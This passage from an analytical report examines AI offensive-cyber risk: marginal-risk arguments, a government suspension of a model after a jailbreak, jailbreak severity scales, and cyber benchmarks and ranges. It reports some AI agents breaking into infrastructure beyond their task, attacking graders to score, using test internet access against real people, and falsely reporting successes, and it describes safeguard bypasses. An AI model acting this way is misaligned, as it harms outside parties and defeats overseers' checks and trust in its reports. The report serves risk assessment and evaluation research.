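| Vulnerabilities used in mass attacks | A handful still account for most attacks | Attackers use many more, including complex ones |
| How long criminals keep an exploit | Until it stops paying, which took about two years in the older data | They regularly replace exploits that still work |
| How intruders get into ordinary companies | Mostly through stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws | New zero-days become a leading route |
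| What criminals use AI for | Mostly fraud, administration and ordinary programming | Novices buy AI exploit tools and succeed with them |

The test can only begin once attackers have such models. Even then, people who fear the models can attribute a year with little exploitation to slow adoption, and sceptics can respond to a rise by pointing out, as Elze does, that the time between disclosure and exploitation was shrinking long before AI could write exploits. A fair comparison would therefore measure any rise against that earlier trend.

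All four rows describe everyday crime, so one disastrous attack by a state using a model would barely change them. Even if every prediction came true, OpenAI's worry about a single actor hacking military or industrial systems would remain.

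## The view that only the difference from existing tools counts

A model that is dangerous in criminals' hands can still change little if they already have tools that work as well. Some researchers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm that would not have happened without it. On this view, a developer isn't to blame for attacks that its model doesn't make more likely, and a government gains little by blocking a model while equally useful ones remain available.

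### An argument about open models

The argument became prominent in a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work on their dangers and found that researchers disagreed partly because they had made different assumptions and examined different parts of the problem. They proposed a six-step framework to make the comparison explicit.

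An analyst first specifies the threat, such as novices using an open model to break into the file-transfer servers from the earlier example. The analyst then estimates how often this would happen without open models and how well existing defences would cope. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what the model would add, and judges how hard it would be to defend against the additional attacks. This last judgement can change the conclusion, because a model that helps attackers may also help maintainers patch faster. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

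Any measure of uplift depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that Bommasani, Kapoor and others had suggested comparing open models either with closed models or with older technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to explain why the marginal risk is low in some cases. In others, including cyberattacks, they found too little research to say how large it was. An unknown risk isn't necessarily small, and it's unclear from the marginal-risk argument who has to produce the missing evidence. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule, uncertainty is a reason to hold a model back, but a supporter of open models could equally treat it as a reason not to interfere.

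### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disputed this question while a model was already in public use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block access to the model's most dangerous cyber abilities.

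Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards.

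At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute until the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. CNAS points out that it was also the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

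In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Such a jailbreak works for only a few forbidden requests rather than a wide range of them. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

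The government gave a different account. Officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", CNAS reports. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that two days after the directive, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The officials were therefore objecting partly to the company's conduct, which a comparison with other models couldn't address.

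*White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a WIRED report that in late June White House officials wanted Anthropic to block every jailbreak before Fable 5 could return, which security experts considered impossible. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle, though good defences can make jailbreaks much harder to find.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, on 26 June, but only to approved US organisations. By Bove's account, these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

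### What Anthropic's comparison established

While the models were offline, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could produce what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

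This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report. An attacker has no reason to trick Fable 5 into writing an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and doesn't say in its account how many attempts each model had or how much direction it received. These details matter most for finding the vulnerabilities, because a model that can confirm a flaw when pointed at the right code may be much worse at discovering it in a large program.

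The outputs were also only a sample of what the jailbreak might have produced. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A defender of the directive could argue that the marginal risk came from what the next user would try with the same technique, which officials couldn't know on 12 June.

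Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers, which screen requests and answers, to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would reach only harmless or routine work. The company replies that Amazon's technique got no further than this "safety margin", and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

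CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. A first bypass can evidently lead to a more useful one. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the reported findings added little, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the jailbreak posed little risk.

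Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. After the model returned, some users complained that it was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

If the marginal-risk argument is right about the Amazon findings, this repair achieved very little. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the user still gets equivalent help. The repair makes more sense as a precaution against what else the technique might have unlocked, or as a way to restore the government's trust.

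### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the draft was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

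The draft that Anthropic published shortly after Fable 5's return has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that helps only novices, and unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to sort it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and offensive tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
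- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

Scorers add up the four results and convert the total into a level from CJS-0, for findings of no concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each point also stands for a several-fold increase, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. A capability gain of zero ends the scoring at once, just as a zero factor makes a whole product zero. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed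 a critical flaw in widely used software or can't be blocked quickly.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a public model to turn patches for one type of memory flaw, like the one in the file-transfer server, into working exploits. No other public model can do this. Experts can, but the model cuts their work from two weeks to a day. The jailbreak takes about ten tries, and the researcher tells only the developer. A month later somebody posts it online, and five months after that an open-weight model appears that does the same work without a jailbreak. The scores below are invented and assume all four criteria run from 0 to 4.

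| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After somebody posts it online | After the open-weight model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | 7 points | 11 points | CJS-0 |

Companies with unpatched servers are in the most danger in the last column, because anyone can now get such exploits without a jailbreak. Yet the jailbreak gets its lowest rating there. That is reasonable if the developer uses the rating to decide how urgently to repair its safeguards, since a repair would no longer deprive attackers of much. But reading the same rating as a measure of the danger to the companies would be a serious mistake.

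Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on timing. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour today would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand highlighted this shifting baseline as important for judging whether a jailbreak creates any new risk.

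CNAS proposed a rival set of criteria a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. One criterion is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, although an agent that can keep working past its safeguards could do far more than a model that gives one forbidden answer. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against a range of models, so that the company whose model is in question no longer makes the crucial comparison itself.

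Anthropic set up a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks but doesn't pay for reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts this with the company's much more restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 dispute rather than to the severity of the risks.

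Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A proposal from the industry's association is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft, but it was still a proposal five months after the dispute.

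### Small steps that add up

The main trouble with a moving baseline is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that five models come out in succession, and that each enables 10% more harm than the one before. Harm after the fifth release is then

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

times what it was at the start, an increase of 61%. If developers hold back only models that add at least 20%, all five go out. Measured against the starting point, the second model would already have crossed the line, at 21%.

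The absolute gain also grows with each model when the percentage gain stays the same. The first model adds 10 points to a starting level of 100, while the fifth adds almost 15. A developer could divide one large improvement into several small releases so that none looked important.

A developer's own models contribute to the baseline too. Five of the eight models that Anthropic names as able to reproduce the Fable 5 exploit are its own. Fable 5's safeguards also depend on a baseline, because they aim to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, the safeguards can allow Fable 5 to give more help.

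Defenders of the marginal-risk view can correctly reply that nobody decides on the whole 61%. The developer of the fifth model can prevent only the last 15 points, and blaming it for the other 46 would be unfair. But all five developers can say the same while the total keeps rising, so marginal risk is a poor rule for a long series of decisions, even though it is the right measure of what one decision changes.

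### When a rival goes first

A similar problem arises when two developers have equally capable models. Suppose that attackers do $5 million of damage a year without either model and $50 million with one or both. Once the first developer releases its model without adequate safeguards, the second can release its own and truthfully say that it added no damage. The first can then refuse to withdraw its model because attackers would still have the second. Each model now has a marginal risk of zero, although together they add $45 million of damage a year.

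OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers this situation with a clause that lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) criticises this clause. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But the last condition is itself a marginal test, which the second developer in the example would pass.

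Developers may soon have reason to use such a clause. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in tests that cheaply broke those of two rival models. But a rival's weak safeguards excuse releasing only the abilities that the rival's model has. If Fable 5 can find flaws that the other models can't, its safeguards still deny attackers that ability, even if the other models are easy to jailbreak.

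It also matters whether anyone can withdraw the rival's model. A rival that hosts its model can repair the safeguards or shut the service down, but doing so would protect less if a second unsafe model had been released. A strict version of the marginal-risk view would therefore include in the baseline only help that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models and published exploits. Under that rule, the baseline for Fable 5 includes Kimi K2.7 but not GPT-5.5.

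### Fixing the baseline

Another remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Later releases can't raise that baseline, so small increases eventually add up and reach a threshold.

But a fixed baseline becomes less useful as it ages. A new model may be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 and still no better than one that anybody can download. Withholding it would deprive defenders and ordinary users of its benefits without denying attackers anything. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, calls the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and suggests that developers might benefit from harmonising their approaches.

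Developers could compare a model with the tools available on a fixed date to judge how much the danger has grown, and so how strong the safeguards and defences across the industry need to be. To decide whether holding back a particular model would reduce that danger, they could compare it with today's tools.

Fable 5 added nothing by writing the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, even against a baseline fixed at the end of 2025, because Haiku 4.5 was already available and could write it. Anthropic would have to test older models before it could say the same about finding the vulnerabilities, since the three models it names for that task all came out in 2026.

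## Whether test results carry over to defended systems

Anthropic based its case in the Fable 5 dispute on a small test of which other models could write the same exploit demonstration. Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but not whether that ability would get an attacker into a company that is actively defending itself. Testers have tried to find out with more realistic tests, which now range from competition puzzles to a university's working network.

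### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag task, a model attacks a small practice system and proves it succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 39 of these tasks from four hacking competitions, including cryptography, web attacks and taking compiled programs apart. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives results from July 2026 in which GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks, at a cost of $1.16 per solved task. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nine attempts in ten and scored 9.4%. Because of these refusals, ranking the models by score alone would nearly reverse their order of ability.

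At most, solving a puzzle shows that a model knows a technique and can apply it to a target designed to be broken. The model may have got the flag without carrying out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at tasks from four collections, looking for signs that the model had carried out an attack before it got the flag. They found such signs for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the collection, and Cybench had the lowest share. Counting only these flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models.

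Models found at least some of the other flags without cheating. Human reviewers looked at 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. They judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and had remembered nine from training. Two AI models did most of the other judging, though security researchers who checked a tenth of the cases usually agreed with them.

In puzzle tests, the model is also given its target. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the firm Irregular pointed agents at a whole web domain that hosted nine tasks, instead of at one task at a time. The agents jumped between parts of the site and missed some flags. Each flag they found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, but still no more than $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

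Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, and a model succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in web applications. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites top scores of 20% on CyberGym and up to 13% on CVE-Bench, but these come from the benchmarks' original 2025 papers and don't show how well models of late 2026 would do. A success on CyberGym shows that the model understood a flaw well enough to reach it in a large program. As the file-transfer example showed, an attacker who can crash a server may still be far from controlling it. In web applications, the gap between triggering a flaw and doing serious harm is usually small, because one successful request may be enough to read a private file or copy a database.

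### From a crash to control of a browser

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets between the crash and full control. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all reported in 2024 or later. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws against the version in use, even though the flaws are already public. The model receives a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, the source code and standard research tools. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

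The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five levels. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each of three models reached each level in May 2026, counting the best of three attempts. It splits the top level in two.

| Level | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Make V8 run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
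| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Gain some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Reach memory outside that sandbox, or learn where things are stored there | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program to a place of the attacker's choosing | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that tested only whether the models could cause a crash would have given Mythos Preview 90% and GPT-5.5 66%, which makes them look fairly similar. When the test was whether they could run their own code, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview also surprised specialists by succeeding on one flaw through a route that Lee and another exploit author had privately discussed and rejected as too complicated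 to work reliably.

Since the flaws and many write-ups about them are public, a model may have learned some of the answers in training. Lee and Brumley tried to stop memorised answers from passing. Their grading program runs each submission three times and rearranges the memory each time, so an exploit that relies on an address copied from a write-up will fail. It rejected 429 submissions with fixed addresses. But a good exploit works out the addresses each time it runs, so it would pass even if the model had memorised it, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

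This gap matters for Astra's perfect score, which OpenAI thought might be partly due to training data. Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's replacement test of 20 newer V8 flaws.

Much of the drop may come from the scoring, since the perfect score counted a flaw as solved if any of five attempts worked. The 39.0% must be an average over repeated attempts, because 39.0% of 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws. If Astra had the same 39% chance of exploiting each of the newer flaws, and its attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in five would be

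1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92

The two scores would then be 100% and 92%, a small difference. If Astra instead succeeded almost every time on eight of the flaws and never on the other twelve, five attempts would raise its score only to about 40%. The published average is consistent with both cases, but Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer test in either one.

OpenAI notes that Astra's results reflect the access it gives to vetted security professionals, not the version most people use. ExploitBench also runs V8 by itself, without the browser's outer sandbox, which is a different sandbox from the one in the table. The benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit works when the attacker doesn't know the target's exact version, or whether it gets past security software. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

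ExploitGym is broader, with 898 tasks in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, but it scores each task only as a success or failure. By default, it disables some of the defences that real systems use. Success under those conditions shows that a model can write exploits, but is much weaker evidence that it can exploit hardened targets.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, which showed that the tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI later used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. A model that breaks into the grading system can get a high score without solving the task, though it has still shown that it can break into a system.

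BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or patch 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Each task has a price based on the reward the system's owner had offered for the flaw, so a success involves a flaw that somebody thought worth paying to fix. The patching tasks also allow a comparison between attack and defence. However, the prices reflect what owners would pay for a report, which may be far from what a criminal could earn. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models scored about 50% or below on BountyBench's finding task in December 2025.

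### Simulated company networks

A break-in gives an attacker one machine, and none of these benchmarks tests what a model does next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved on to cyber ranges partly for this reason. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Ghanem (2025) said that capture-the-flag tasks lack realism, are limited in complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

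One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. The designers planted a route through the network for models to find. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026.

By 1 December, two models had solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, encrypted or signed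 internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for attacks.

A model starts with a computer on the network but no password. Its goal is to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. It receives no hints or human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
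| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The testers were most struck that both versions of Astra got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, an approach AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

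A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. According to Thesis9, AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the same advantage, so the router error alone can't explain Astra's success. But that success is better evidence of what Astra can do once inside a company's network than of whether it can get in from the internet.

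AISI had also switched off several Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, is meant to stop intruders from stealing login secrets from a computer's memory, a theft that commonly lets them move from one machine to the next. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. This simpler network made the attack easier in one way and harder in another, since a larger and messier network takes longer to explore but usually has more ways in.

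The most important thing missing was people. Security software ran on the machines, but no team, human or AI, investigated its alerts or threw the model out. A model could therefore set off an alarm and carry on without any penalty. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, and that a model never fails in any other way. It would then complete the attack with probability

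0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about one time in five. The 5% is invented, and real chances vary from step to step, but it shows that a perfect score on an unwatched range is compatible with mostly failing on a watched one. How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that doesn't care which company it robs could attack five companies and expect about one success, at very little cost. A spy who needs one particular company's secrets might get only one chance.

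The limited evidence on evading detection suggests slower progress there. Irregular gave Astra short tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded on 100% of the tasks about attacking networks, compared with 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% and 51% on evasion. These were separate exercises, not attacks on a network with a security team, and a model that evades detection half the time is still a serious problem for a defender. But the results are a reason to doubt that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol would be as large on a monitored network.

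AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This should correct for the router mistake and show how hard it is to get in, but it wouldn't by itself show whether a model can avoid being caught. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day as the results, without waiting for that evidence, and warned in it that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

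### Real software and devices

The designers of a range decide how realistic to make it, and may leave out an obstacle without noticing. Irregular avoids some of this problem by testing models on products that people use. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of phones, routers, databases and other software, with no planted flaws and with their normal defences in place where the setup allows. Each task gives the model a fixed starting position, such as an app without special permissions, and a fixed goal, such as reading the messages on a phone. The model succeeds if it obtains a hidden value that it could see only by reaching the goal.

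A success here often means the model has found a zero-day in a current product, which no simulation can show. The flaw may also exist wherever else people use that product. One of Astra's exploits worked on several versions of a popular open-source database, including the latest, and let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it.

The price of realism is that nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, or whether it has a solution at all. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code. Its results for Astra suggest that these predictions are rough:

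| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard tasks, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Astra's overall lead doesn't depend on these difficulty labels, but saying that a model has reached the "hard" level means little if it did worse on the medium tasks. Irregular therefore advises reading the results across the whole set.

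Real products also change. Once a vendor patches a flaw that a model found, testers can't reuse that discovery as a fresh test, and a newly published technique may make an impossible task easy within months. Scores from different months are therefore a poor measure of progress, even if the tasks have the same names. Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

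FrontierCyber's tasks don't normally penalise a model for setting off alarms. Irregular says it could add this by requiring a model to reach its goal without triggering certain alerts or limits. Its separate test of longer attacks, CyScenarioBench, comes closer to a full operation because the model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts.

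### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues tested AI agents, with permission, on a large research university's computer science network while people were using it. The network had about 8,000 machines, some open to the internet and others reachable only from inside. They also paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities for at least ten hours. The AI agents worked from the same kind of computer as the professionals. A researcher watched them throughout and could stop them at any time.

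The group tested six existing agents and one of its own, called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, up to eight of which worked at once, and a separate component checks whether their findings are real. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

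Each finding earned points for severity, from 1 to 8, and for technical complexity. If the tester had exploited the flaw, its complexity score was

difficulty of finding it + difficulty of exploiting it

A tester who had only confirmed that the flaw existed received

difficulty of finding it − 0.2 × difficulty of exploiting it

The scores therefore favour people and agents who exploit the flaws they find. Oddly, a tester who confirms a flaw without exploiting it gets fewer points the harder the flaw would have been to exploit.

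| Tester | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

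The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, but it cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional at $60. Lin and colleagues also emphasise that an AI agent can cost $18 an hour, but that figure is for the version that used only GPT-5, which finished seventh.

The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page. It also reported successes that hadn't happened, in one case mistaking a redirect back to the login page for a successful login.

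When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had the technical skill and that its main weakness was choosing where to look.

The defence was not realistic even on this live network, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had the same advantage, so the comparison between them and the agents is fair, but we can't tell from the results how many of either would have been caught. The scoring also rewarded finding many flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one good route and has every reason to avoid detection. With ten professionals and one run of each agent, the exact ranking could easily have been different. Since the models date from 2025, agents could probably do more on the same network now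 than the study found.

### Errors in both directions

The university study is also some of the best evidence that testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. On Cybench, which has short tasks, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Comparing the tools only on Cybench would therefore have suggested that they hardly mattered.

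A setup that helps one model can hurt another. Lee and Brumley tried interrupting models during ExploitBench with advice, such as a reminder to submit what they had so far. With this advice, GPT-5.5 gained some control over memory for 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. A larger budget can also help. Kassianik and colleagues found that raising the spending limit per attempt from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted one open-weight model's score on Cybench from 76% to 86%. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

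Safety precautions can also limit a model's performance in tests. AISI used to give agents internet access in some of its tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents used this access against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter controls and live monitoring. Zero Energy then ran without any internet access, so the models couldn't look up documentation or download tools as an attacker would. The precaution is clearly justified, but it means a contained test may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model.

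Leaked tasks cause the opposite error by inflating scores. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a reused collection but only 6.3% in live competitions. The live tasks may also have been harder, so remembered or copied answers may not explain the whole difference. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from solutions posted online. To avoid this problem, Irregular uses current products and OpenAI uses 20 recent flaws, but both sets of tasks will need replacing as the answers become public.

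AISI calls its Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a skilled human partner could get more out of the models. That is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, but the result isn't a floor on the danger to a particular company. The company may have a security team that would have stopped the attack, and its attackers may not be able to get the version that AISI tested.

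That version had its cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Testing without safeguards is the right way to learn what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its protections, but the result overstates, possibly by a lot, how much the model would help anyone else. The difference can be large when safeguards work. Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench, although it could surely have solved most of the puzzles without its safeguards.

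## Whether novices, experts or autonomous agents gain most

How much an attacker gains from a model depends partly on what the attacker could already do. Researchers measure the gain with human uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't.

### What the RAND trial found

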